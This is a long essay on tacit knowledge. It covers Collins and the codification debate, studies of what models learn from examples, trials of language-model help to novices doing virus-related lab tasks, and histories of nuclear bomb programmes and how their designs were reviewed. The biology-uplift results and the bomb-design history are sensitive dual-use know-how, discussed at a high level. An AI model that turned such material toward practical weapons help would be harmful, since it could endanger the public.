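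Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic. The rider has to know what drivers in that city will put up with and what a glance from one of them means, and these conventions differ from place to place and keep changing. Trades have similar conventions about how tight "hand-tight" is and how clean a "clean" surface must be. Collins regards only this kind as strongly tacit. Nobody knows how to describe the way people absorb it, and he thought engineers would have to solve what he called the socialization problem before a machine could have it.

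People disagree about whether this last obstacle can be overcome even in principle. In the sapphire article, Collins noted that reductionists expect the physics and chemistry of the brain to eventually explain all human abilities, while others think that abilities such as language are irreducibly social, so no account of a single brain will capture them. He thought that people who study experiments need not wait for the answer, because even the knowledge that people can state today depends on linguistic abilities that nobody can fully explain. And as long as science develops, new experiments will keep going through a stage when nobody fully understands them and some of the skill can be passed on only through personal contact. A new design is usually at that stage when it reaches a reviewer.

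### The codification debate

Some economists think that most talk of tacit knowledge treats a question of cost as a philosophical one. Cowan, David and Foray's *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) argued that people leave much knowledge uncodified because codifying it would cost more than it returned. Somebody has to develop a vocabulary, write the instructions and test them on people who don't already know the answer, and this pays only if enough people will use the result. The paper also described groups who knew their manual so well that nobody opened it any more. A visitor who saw no manual in use would mistake the group's knowledge for tacit knowledge.

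This fits the laser case fairly well. In 1971 a dozen laboratories wanted a TEA laser, some of them competed with each other, and nobody stood to gain from writing a good manual. Cowan and his colleagues did not claim that all knowledge could be put into words. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, a later article that uses their framework, describes a range from inarticulable to fully codified knowledge. They were interested in the large middle of this range, where incentives determine whether knowledge gets written down.

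In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (2002), Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall replied that people can rarely write down a body of knowledge completely without losing some of what made it useful, that most useful knowledge is a mixture of the codified and the tacit, and that codifying more is not always progress. Research on food-safety inspectors, cited by Spangher, Huang and colleagues in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), provides an example. Inspectors who applied the same written rules to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work, rather than adding more rules, reduced the disagreement.

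The economists are probably right about many of the cases that people cite as tacit knowledge. Their argument suggests that designers will tend to write down too little unless reviewers reject documents that lack detail, because the designer does the writing and the reviewer gets much of the benefit. But paying the glassblower more would not have produced the missing instruction, since she was unaware of it. Someone would also have had to suspect that there was something to observe, and pay for an observer.

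### Whether hidden knowledge explains anything

The philosopher Stephen Turner doubts that there is any shared tacit knowledge to write down. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he questioned theorists' assumption that when members of a group act alike for no stated reason, they all carry the same unspoken knowledge. He asked how this knowledge could pass from one person to another, since a learner sees only what other people do, and many different inner arrangements could produce the same behaviour. Turner thought it simpler to say that each person forms habits through her own history of trial and correction, and that the corrections make everyone's performances similar enough.

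Turner discussed Collins's version in the *Introduction* (2014) to *Understanding the Tacit*. Collins had offered his account to the "ontologically bashful", which Turner took to mean readers who do not want to believe in a collective mind. A defender of Collins can reply that people's habits change together. Someone who returns to a country after thirty years away speaks slightly outdated slang, and an explanation that mentions only her own habits seems to leave out the shared language she lost touch with.

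Turner's objection matters in practice even if he is wrong about society. Two fitters whose joints have always held may not be doing the same thing, so a reviewer who interviews one of them hasn't necessarily learned what the other would do with an unfamiliar alloy. Similarly, any imitator that has matched an expert's answers on past cases may have reached them in a different way, and may disagree with the expert on a new kind of case.

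In *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton accept that tacit knowledge exists but argue that people can articulate all of it, if words that depend on the setting count. They reject the idea that people can put everything they know into words that mean the same in every setting. Checkhov, for example, can tighten the clamp and say "this tight". A competent physicist standing beside the clamp would understand exactly what he knows, but someone reading those words in a letter would not.

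Collins would describe the same scene as passing on ostensive knowledge, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as articulation. Gascoigne and Thornton's view makes the knowledge less mysterious and implies that the reviewer should go to the workshop. It doesn't help her if she stays at her desk, because she can't learn from a drawing what someone in the workshop means by "this tight".

### What a model can learn from examples

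Programmers once had to state a rule before a computer could follow it, so computers seemed unable to acquire tacit skills. Machine learning removes that requirement. Engineers give a model many examples with the right answers, and training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers match. With enough labelled photographs, a model might learn to sort chicks by sex even if no chick-sexer had explained how.

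This kind of skill fits the usual definitions of tacit and explicit knowledge poorly. The weights are symbols that anyone can store, copy and send to a stranger, so the knowledge is explicit under MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition. Yet a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model produces one answer rather than another. Having a complete copy of the weights may therefore not help an overseer judge a design the model has produced.

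Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's judgement a model can learn from examples but not from stated criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields, including mathematics, software, law, academic publishing and humour. From these they made 42 prediction tasks, such as which conference papers reviewers accepted and which short stories readers voted up. People had made these judgements in the ordinary course of things rather than for the study.

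For each task they built three predictors. The first used only programs, which can check things like whether a software change breaks any tests. The second added written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps", which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) applied to each text. The third, the full model, was trained directly on the texts and people's decisions about them, and also used the criteria scores. They called the second predictor's advantage over the first the verifiability gap, and the full model's advantage over the second the articulability gap.

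Each predictor's score was how often it ranked a text that people chose above one that they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On stories from an online writing forum, the programs and criteria together scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. The criteria therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of the predictable preference. They captured at least 85% in software, mathematics, journalism and law, although they missed more than a quarter on some individual tasks in mathematics and software. In humour, fiction and academic peer review they captured between 61% and 85%. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers had expected, and the criteria captured about 85% of what made readers vote for them.

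The gap remained after the researchers accounted for criteria they might have missed. They used four automatic methods to search for more criteria until new ones added very little, then used capture–recapture to estimate the value of those they had not found. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animals again. The gap also remained when the researchers improved the wording of the criteria and allowed for a better language model to apply them. However, the full model's score on the stories is probably somewhat too high, because the model had learned cues unrelated to quality. The researchers estimate that removing all of these cues would lower the score towards 0.73, leaving a much smaller gap.

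The full model seems to have learned something real. When it and the criteria disagreed about which academic paper was most likely to gather citations, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. The gap between them also tended to be larger where more people took part in a judgment (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), as we would expect from Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. But Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an economist could reasonably suspect that a well-paid expert would have closed part of the gap.

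The bigger difficulty in applying this to designs is that people's preferences don't test whether something works. On a mathematics website, programs that checked correctness hardly predicted which answer the questioner would accept (0.55 at best), while criteria such as a brief, clear argument did better (about 0.65). A model trained on reviewers' past approvals would learn the reviewers' preferences and blind spots, and would presumably have approved the pump. A model trained on which pumps later leaked might learn to associate the grease with leaks without anybody having mentioned it, but somebody would first have to build many pumps and keep records of them.

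### Novices in the laboratory, with and without a language model

Language models can also put into words much that beginners once had to ask a colleague about. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems solved at a computer. The novices using models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

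In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading language models, and the other 76 access to the internet with all language models blocked. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, ranging from measuring out liquids to keeping cells alive, that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no methods, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

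Only four of the 77 participants with a model (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three central tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The result suggests that written advice does not replace practice, even when it comes from a source that beats experts on written questions, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues estimated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

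Other results lean towards some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and those with a model succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the group with models got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

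The people without a language model may tell us more about tacit knowledge. More than half of them learned to grow cells without a teacher. The planners had expected this to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how healthy cells look from a mentor. None of the laser builders Collins interviewed had managed anything similar from written sources. One difference is that the cell growers could watch videos. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys such skills better than text. A film can show roughly how tight "this tight" is, and it reaches people who will never meet the person in it. But films of cell growing exist because thousands of laboratories do it and some have recorded it, and there can be no such film for a design that nobody has built.

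*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for a task in which they had to join pieces of DNA, and found that many people with a model had failed because they used the wrong pieces. Participants had to choose the pieces from a list before starting at the bench, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones, and only 12 succeeded, which suggested that poor bench skills were the main obstacle. But many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used a method that could not work. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, which is 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The 41% may be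 too generous, because the 31 people it leaves out might have done worse at the bench even with the right pieces and method.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. So some of what had looked like missing tacit knowledge was wrong written advice that the novices did not catch. Hong and colleagues had already suggested that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, whereas a trained biologist can discard the bad advice. Nobody in the trial measured this directly, but it would explain why the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

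Newer AI models still seem to help researchers less with laboratory experiments than with their other work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this among working researchers, who otherwise use AI a great deal. One reason may be that laboratory work keeps requiring people to decide what matters. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug and genetics laboratories, gave AI agents everything on file before each decision, and asked them to propose the next experiment. They marked each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, and the other three met 18% to 30%.

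This marking is harsh on an agent that had a good idea of its own. But the agents interpreted the earlier experiments well, and their responses to a one-sentence hint from the researchers showed that they already had the knowledge they needed but had failed to see that it applied. The Glasgow group had a similar problem with the short thread in the Russians' diagram. A hint solves this problem, but it has to come from a person who already knows what matters.

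## Why making a bomb from known physics or copied documents took years

A laboratory that failed to build a TEA laser lost fairly little. Governments that wanted an atomic bomb could spend almost anything, choose their best people and, in a few cases, start from another country's design. If good documents and able people were enough, these governments should have finished the design work quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, looked at whether they did, and also interviewed American weapons designers. *Knowing Machines* reprints the study as *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*.

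An atomic bomb has to bring enough plutonium or enriched uranium together fast enough for a chain reaction to run away before the material blows itself apart. A gun design fires one piece of the material into another, while an implosion design uses a shell of explosive to squeeze the material from all sides. Both ideas have been public for decades.

### Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

The physicists who went to the new American laboratory at Los Alamos in spring 1943 already had the idea of the bomb. Robert Serber summarised what they knew in five lectures that April. They correctly calculated that it could be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical bomb, though George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, had argued that it would be only a tenth as effective.

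The physicists were much worse at predicting how hard the bomb would be to make. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought the rest would be easy and obvious once they had the plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, that autumn, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

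Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of it to jobs that turned out to be harder than they had looked. The physicists had expected to buy a suitable gun from the armed forces. No existing gun that was small and light enough to fit in an aircraft could fire a projectile fast enough, so the laboratory had to design most of the gun itself, with help from the Navy's senior gun designer. To study the first tiny samples of plutonium, it hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling very small things. Implosion required explosives cast more precisely than anyone had needed before, and the castings kept coming out with cracks and bubbles.

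The project's worst setback came from the plutonium itself, not from a lack of skill. In spring 1944 the laboratory found that plutonium made in reactors gave off far more stray neutrons than the earlier samples, which had come from a different kind of machine. In a gun-type bomb, those neutrons would probably have started the chain reaction too early and wasted most of the material. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun in July, and Oppenheimer had to be talked out of resigning. As with the valve with the brittle joint, a reviewer in 1943 would have had no reason to reject the design, and no gunsmith's instinct could have helped her. But the laboratory could find the fault by measuring the new plutonium, without building the weapon.

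The physicists then had to make implosion work. Their early work on it was "too formal and mathematical", and Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids, is said to have supplied, in conversation, most of the simple physical intuition they lacked. In trials with harmless metal in place of plutonium, the material moved inward more slowly than the model predicted and seemed to throw out jets, which some people suspected were an optical illusion.

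It is hard to say how much of this was tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists may just have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. They think the history suggests otherwise, but admit that the historians they relied on were not asking this question. A gun designer could probably have warned the physicists about the gun, but nobody could have told them in advance how to cast the explosive.

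The laboratory tested the plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, partly because it still doubted that implosion would work. It never tested a complete uranium gun bomb because, Dennis explains, there would not have been enough uranium for a second one before January 1946. That design was first detonated over Hiroshima, so the physicists had judged it correctly from calculations and trials of its parts.

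### The Soviet copy

Klaus Fuchs, the spy in Polanyi's story about the photographs, worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. In the second half of 1945, these reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They had begun their own design but decided that copying the American bomb would be safer. None of them had worked on the American project or could ask anyone who had.

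The Soviet team tested its copy on 29 August 1949, four years after receiving the documents. That was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, an official asked why he needed so many, but the laboratory eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The engineering gave the most trouble, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy to take charge of it. The finished bomb was very close to the American one but not identical.

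Much of the Soviet delay came simply from a shortage of uranium. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 the country did not know where it would get its uranium. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project in some way, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says that an American-led trust had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known supply. He thinks the uranium shortage and ruined heavy industry slowed the Soviet project more than anything else.

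Khariton's team may also have repeated the American work because they could not trust the documents. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran both the secret police and the bomb project, had suspected that earlier reports from British spies were a trap, so anyone working for him had good reason to check everything. Khariton also had an interest in stressing how much his team had done themselves. He and Smirnov wrote *The Khariton version* (1993) to refute the claim that spies, not physicists, were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. The National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents, estimates that espionage saved a year or two. If so, the documents were useful but left most of the work to do.

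The Americans who had just built the bomb were poor judges of how long a copy would take. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Two physicists, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, estimated in 1946 that another country would need five. Gordin found that people with more secret information tended to give longer, less accurate estimates. Groves had identified the right obstacles, but he did not foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would drive the country to overcome them.

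### The British copy

The British had the personal contact that the Soviets lacked. More than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. In 1946 an American law ended the collaboration, and the following year Britain began its own project and chose to copy the plutonium bomb. The scientists had left their written records behind, as agreed, so they compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because he remembered the work extremely well, having reported it to the Soviets.

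It still took five years, until October 1952. The scientists could list the parts of the bomb and explain the principle, but they had not worked in every division of Los Alamos, and MacKenzie and Spinardi describe the scientists' knowledge of the practical work as patchy. For example, none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack. They felt confident about the explosives, but they never found a way to stop the castings from shrinking unevenly. The first plan, in 1944, was for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the project had more than 5,000 staff, including over 1,000 on weapons, in addition to its industrial workers.

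Other parts of the British government also refused to release skilled staff, there was less money for producing plutonium, and the team had to repeat experiments whose results were in the files at Los Alamos. Those results were explicit knowledge that someone could have mailed to the team.

The British also failed to make a copy, although they badly wanted the safety of a proven design. The Americans had assembled their bomb on the ground. The British thought it too dangerous to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish assembling it in flight, but then worried that this might start a chain reaction. They changed the central part of the design in 1950 and again in 1951. The second change made the bomb more sensitive to flaws in the explosive, which was the part they could not get right, and only trials in summer 1952 reassured them that the flaws were small enough. A reviewer could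 no longer have relied on the American bomb's record to approve the British design.

### Pakistan and Iraq

American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb, reportedly one that China had tested successfully in 1966. Pakistan, which had begun its programme in about 1974, reportedly still took several years to master implosion. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". According to news reports that Dennis cites, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If so, a shortage of fuel explains less of the delay than it did in the Soviet Union. But almost everything known about this case comes from unnamed officials and journalists. Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998, but governments choose when to test partly for political reasons, so the date is weak evidence of when its engineers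 were ready.

Iraq tried to buy what earlier programmes had made themselves. By 1991 it had acquired specialised furnaces and presses, high-speed cameras and relevant software, and it had searched the published literature thoroughly. After the Gulf War, international inspectors examined the programme in more detail than any before it. They found at least five bomb designs, but none was finished and practical. David Dorn, an American weapons designer, called them all primitive but thought each was better than the last.

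The Iraqi designers apparently wanted a bomb small enough for a missile and doubted they could make a powerful, even implosion at that size. To compensate, they planned a core so close to a chain reaction that a fire or a small accident might have set it off. One inspector said he would not want to be nearby if it fell off his desk. People with weapons experience were able to find this serious danger by reviewing the design on paper, although nobody had built the bomb.

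MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq to argue that equipment does not replace skill, and one of their sources called the lack of skilled people the programme's critical weakness. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, blames management instead. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. He argues that its scientists were keen at first, but distrustful and domineering leaders wore them down. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it started a crash programme to make one bomb from uranium that France and Russia had supplied years before. The scientists made almost no progress even though they already had the fuel, but they had only a few months.

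Hymans counts 17 countries that made a serious attempt to build a bomb. The seven that started before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. Much more had been published and far more equipment was for sale by the time of these later attempts, so a lack of documents is unlikely to have held them back. Hymans attributes their poorer record to political leaders, who meddled in technical decisions in many of the later programmes. Mao's government often interfered with experts, but the general in charge of China's programme protected his scientists from politics. They tested a bomb in 1964, after nine years of work, which was three years ahead of schedule. The Soviet weapons designers sent to advise them, whom they remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak", gave them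 little help.

The two explanations are hard to separate. People develop practical skill by staying in a job, trying things and admitting what went wrong, and frightened engineers with interfering bosses will do less of all three.

### First tests that worked

The Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have succeeded with their first bomb test, though only the British had worked closely with a team that had already built a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against the view that people can acquire the skill only from someone who has it. It also counts against the view that nobody can judge such a design before trying it, because all five teams apparently judged correctly that their bomb would work before they had ever set one off.

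None of them decided from calculations alone, however. They had spent years testing explosives, circuits and dummy cores, and the British were still worried a few months before their test. These successes suggest that calculation and trials of the parts can be enough, at least for a team that can wait until it is confident. MacKenzie and Spinardi were also writing before North Korea's first test, in 2006, which many analysts think was much weaker than its designers intended.

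The best-known early failures were at the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952. Few of its staff had designed a weapon, but those with clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in spring 1953, both failed. The first explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the bomb. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb, tested a year later, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

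Dennis takes this as evidence that documents cannot replace experience. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and had tried a new material in the core, and new designs often fail even when experienced people make them. Livermore could also draw on the national stock of fuel, so the main consequence of a failure was embarrassment. A country with enough plutonium for one or two bombs had much more reason to be careful. Still, a reviewer who knew only that the designers were clever and that they had read all the files would have been too optimistic about the first two tests.

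### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether physicists without secret knowledge could design a bomb (National Security Archive, 2025). The "Nth country" was whichever country might get one next. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use only published material and unclassified help, including time on a computer. They chose an implosion design partly because it was a more interesting problem than a gun design, which they could have finished much sooner. After about three person-years of work, they submitted their design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

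They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The laboratory evidently thought that an experienced designer would react to a good or bad idea, and that the reaction alone could teach the newcomers something.

The rules also let the physicists get test results without running the tests. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they described each test in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A real Nth country would have had to build the apparatus and run those tests itself, and might have got some of them wrong. So the experiment left out much of the work that had occupied the Soviet and British teams for years.

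Dobson and Selden believed their design was credible without a real test. After they had spent months presenting it to government agencies, Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Nautilus concludes from the experiment that the limiting factor was fuel, not scientific knowledge.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argues that no one showed the design would work. Censors have removed most of the report, but some of the critique by two Livermore reviewers survives. The reviewers ran the design through the laboratory's weapon simulation programs, which the newcomers were not allowed to use, and two of the newcomers' figures did not match the results. They also found the design extremely sensitive to something now censored, and called confidence in the expected yield (the energy released)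 unwarranted. Wellerstein guesses that the design would have produced a few kilotons at most, short of the dozen or so that would have mattered militarily.

The National Security Archive has since published a document that gives some support to the other side. When he introduced the briefings, Frank officially called the experiment a success. But he may have meant that the design was credible, or that it would have exploded, and neither would contradict reviewers who doubted how large the explosion would be. Nobody built the bomb, so we don't know who was right, but the newcomers were more confident in their design than the experienced people who checked it.

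Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done as well as these three, whom he placed in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also thought that stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that understanding was much harder to pass on.

### What the timings leave uncertain

MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against using the length of these programmes to measure how hard it is to design a bomb. Every programme they studied except Livermore had to produce its own fuel while working on the design, and nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the fuel had been available from the start. The time also depended on how urgently a government wanted the bomb and how much it could spend.

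The cost of fuel probably affected the design work too. Los Alamos used more than 20,000 explosive castings in 18 months of trials and rejected many more. Its managers did not mind the expense, because the plutonium had cost about a billion dollars. With so much at stake in one test, a government would naturally spend years making sure it would work. This could help explain why the programmes took so long and why their first tests worked.

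Teams that had no contact with an earlier programme may still have had some practical skill when they started. People can learn to handle nuclear materials in a civilian reactor programme, and Khariton had studied explosives during the war. Carrigan found that successful programmes rarely recruited foreigners but often sent their own scientists abroad to train. The heads of five South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Later teams also knew that a bomb was possible, which, as with Collins's bicycle, gives a learner reason not to give up too soon. Four countries followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and this knowledge may be one reason why three of them took less time than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest another reason, which is that moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb depends less on tacit knowledge than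 building the atomic bomb does.

Every well-documented programme also wanted its first bomb to lead to a more advanced arsenal. A group that would settle for something crude and unreliable might need much less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could succeed with ordinary equipment and published knowledge, if it could get the fuel. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth. In a more cautious analysis that he later co-wrote, Taylor still held that terrorists could build a bomb, but thought the work was unlikely to go smoothly without people experienced in the particular techniques. Nobody is known to have tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi did not think they could rule out success.

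## How nuclear weapons designers judge a design

The time each country took to build a bomb is only indirect evidence of how well engineers judge a design. MacKenzie and Spinardi also asked designers how they told a good design from a bad one. Between 1989 and 1991 they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, almost all from Los Alamos and Livermore. Some had designed weapons, and others were computing specialists who supported the simulations.

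The interviewers had no security clearance and asked nothing about particular weapons, so they could hear designers describe how they judged designs but could not watch them do it. They began with people already known outside the laboratories and found others through them, so they interviewed a disproportionate number of senior staff. They also could not ask everyone the same questions, because the conversation depended on what each person was willing to discuss.

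The laboratories are a useful case because they did so much of their judging on paper. The anthropologist McNamara reports in *Representing Time* (2002) that an idea took six months to five years to get from proposal to test explosion. Her later study of Los Alamos, *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), adds that a complicated test could easily cost tens of millions of dollars and occupy hundreds of people. Designers therefore had to settle most questions before a test, but they saw enough tests to learn of some of their mistakes.

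### The code and its corrections

Designers simulated new ideas with codes, the laboratories' word for programs that calculate how a design will behave. In 1944 a group of women at Los Alamos, many of them scientists' wives, did such calculations on hand-operated machines. By the late 1980s a modern American code had between 100,000 and a million lines, and designers had many codes to choose from. The theory in these codes was mostly standard physics that nobody at the laboratories disputed.

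Theory could not supply every number that a code needed, so designers estimated some of them from past tests. They ran the code on a design they had already tested, compared the output with the measurements, and adjusted the code to fit. They called this normalisation. According to one interviewee, nobody used a new code until it could predict the results of previous tests.

Similarly, a cook whose oven runs hot learns to set the dial twenty degrees low. This works for her usual dishes, but because she doesn't know why the oven runs hot, she can't be sure the same correction will work at a temperature she hasn't checked.

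Weapons designers had a severe form of this problem. George Miller, an associate director of Livermore in the 1980s, writes in his technical assessment *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that designers often had to adjust a code differently for different tests, even when the designs were closely related. A code that matched one weapon well could therefore be a poor guide to the next. To judge how far to trust the output for a new design, someone would also need to know which tests the adjustments were based on and how much the new design differed from the designs tested.

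### Why designers did not rely on the code alone

One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people couldn't write down all the relevant equations, "much less solve them", and that even the most modern codes still omitted major pieces of physics. Another said that the codes accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. These figures must be impressions, since it is not clear how anyone would count phenomena, but both designers used the codes every day.

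Even where the physicists had the right equations, nobody could solve them exactly, because several processes affected one another at once. The people who wrote the codes had to choose approximations, and the interviewees said that choosing them well took experience. The laboratories had always had access to the world's fastest computers, but faster computers did not remove the difficulty.

Designers could only partly correct the codes using tests, because the tests revealed little about what had happened inside the weapon. The explosion destroyed nearby sensors almost immediately. Designers could not put instruments where they most wanted them because, as one said, "then the device won't work". Most of what they measured was the combined result of everything that had happened.

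A household electricity bill has the same limitation. Suppose January's bill is 300 units. One person thinks the heater used 200 and everything else used 100, while another thinks it was the other way round. Both explanations match the total. But if the heater is off in June and other use stays the same, the bill will be 100 units if the first person is right and 200 if the second is. A weapons designer described the same problem with tests. He said that several models might explain a result, and that each might look right for one set of circumstances and "be completely wrong for some other set of circumstances". Designers did not know in advance what those other circumstances were.

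The laboratories tried to overcome this problem by using some tests to study the physics rather than to try out a weapon. These made up between 10% and 30% of American tests, but they had the same problems with instruments as weapon tests.

Sometimes a weapon released much less energy than a modern code had predicted, and nobody could explain why. At other times the code predicted the yield correctly, but the designers did not know why. An unexplained correct prediction is awkward for a reviewer because two errors may have cancelled out, and she cannot know whether they will cancel out again in the next design.

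### What the designer's judgement added

Designers therefore had to decide which parts of a code's output to believe. The interviewees described this as a feel for what would work, including how a weapon would respond to things the code handled badly or not at all, such as ageing, unusual temperatures and small variations in manufacture.

Miller, Brown and Alonso wrote in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987) that there was no such thing as a "thoroughly tested" weapon, because the laboratories could not afford to try each design in every condition it might meet. They added that people may not know beforehand which conditions are important. Designers had to rely on experience to judge how a weapon would behave in untested conditions.

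One interviewee said a new designer needed five years to become useful, even with a background in the relevant physics. Another thought full training might take ten years. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers by one estimate and about seventy by another. The source of the lower estimate put the peak at eighty, in about 1976.

New designers learned mainly by working beside experienced ones. According to McNamara, several projects were under way at once, each at a different stage, so newcomers did not have to wait years to see how a design turned out. They could help prepare one test while colleagues analysed the results of another. They gained responsibility as they took a larger part in the work.

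One designer tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but gave up, saying "It's too dynamic." MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as evidence that part of the knowledge could not be written down, but he may have meant that the field changed faster than he could write. The economists who regard tacit knowledge as a question of cost would add that a manual for fifty people, most of whom can ask the author in person, is hardly worth the years it would take to write.

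### How senior colleagues reviewed a proposal

A younger designer took her simulation results and her interpretation of them to senior colleagues who had seen many tests. They considered both the code's predictions and whether she had used the code sensibly. The laboratories put no design into production without extensive review of this kind.

Reviewers were hard to satisfy. A designer at Livermore told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that for every twenty things people proposed, "maybe one" would reach the test schedule. The designer said he had seen men in tears at the reaction to their proposals.

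If that estimate is roughly right, experienced people turned down about 95% of proposals without building them. Readers of documents in the laser and sapphire crystal cases mostly lacked tacit knowledge, but these reviewers had it. They could criticise an unbuilt design on paper because they remembered how similar ones had behaved.

The figure doesn't show how accurate the reviewers were, though. The laboratories could run only a limited number of tests, so reviewers must have turned down some sound designs because others were more urgent or more interesting. Nobody built the rejected designs to find out how many would have worked. Before the first TEA laser was built, experts had been just as sure that its principle was hopeless, and they were wrong.

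The evidence is better for designs that reviewers accepted. Miller and colleagues told Congress that designers were very successful at predicting the yield of a new device in its first test. They attributed this to designers with long testing experience, who made or reviewed the predictions, and to the fact that most new designs were fairly conservative, with safe margins for error. Weapons fell short more often later, when designers reduced the margins to suit a particular use or tested the weapon in extreme conditions.

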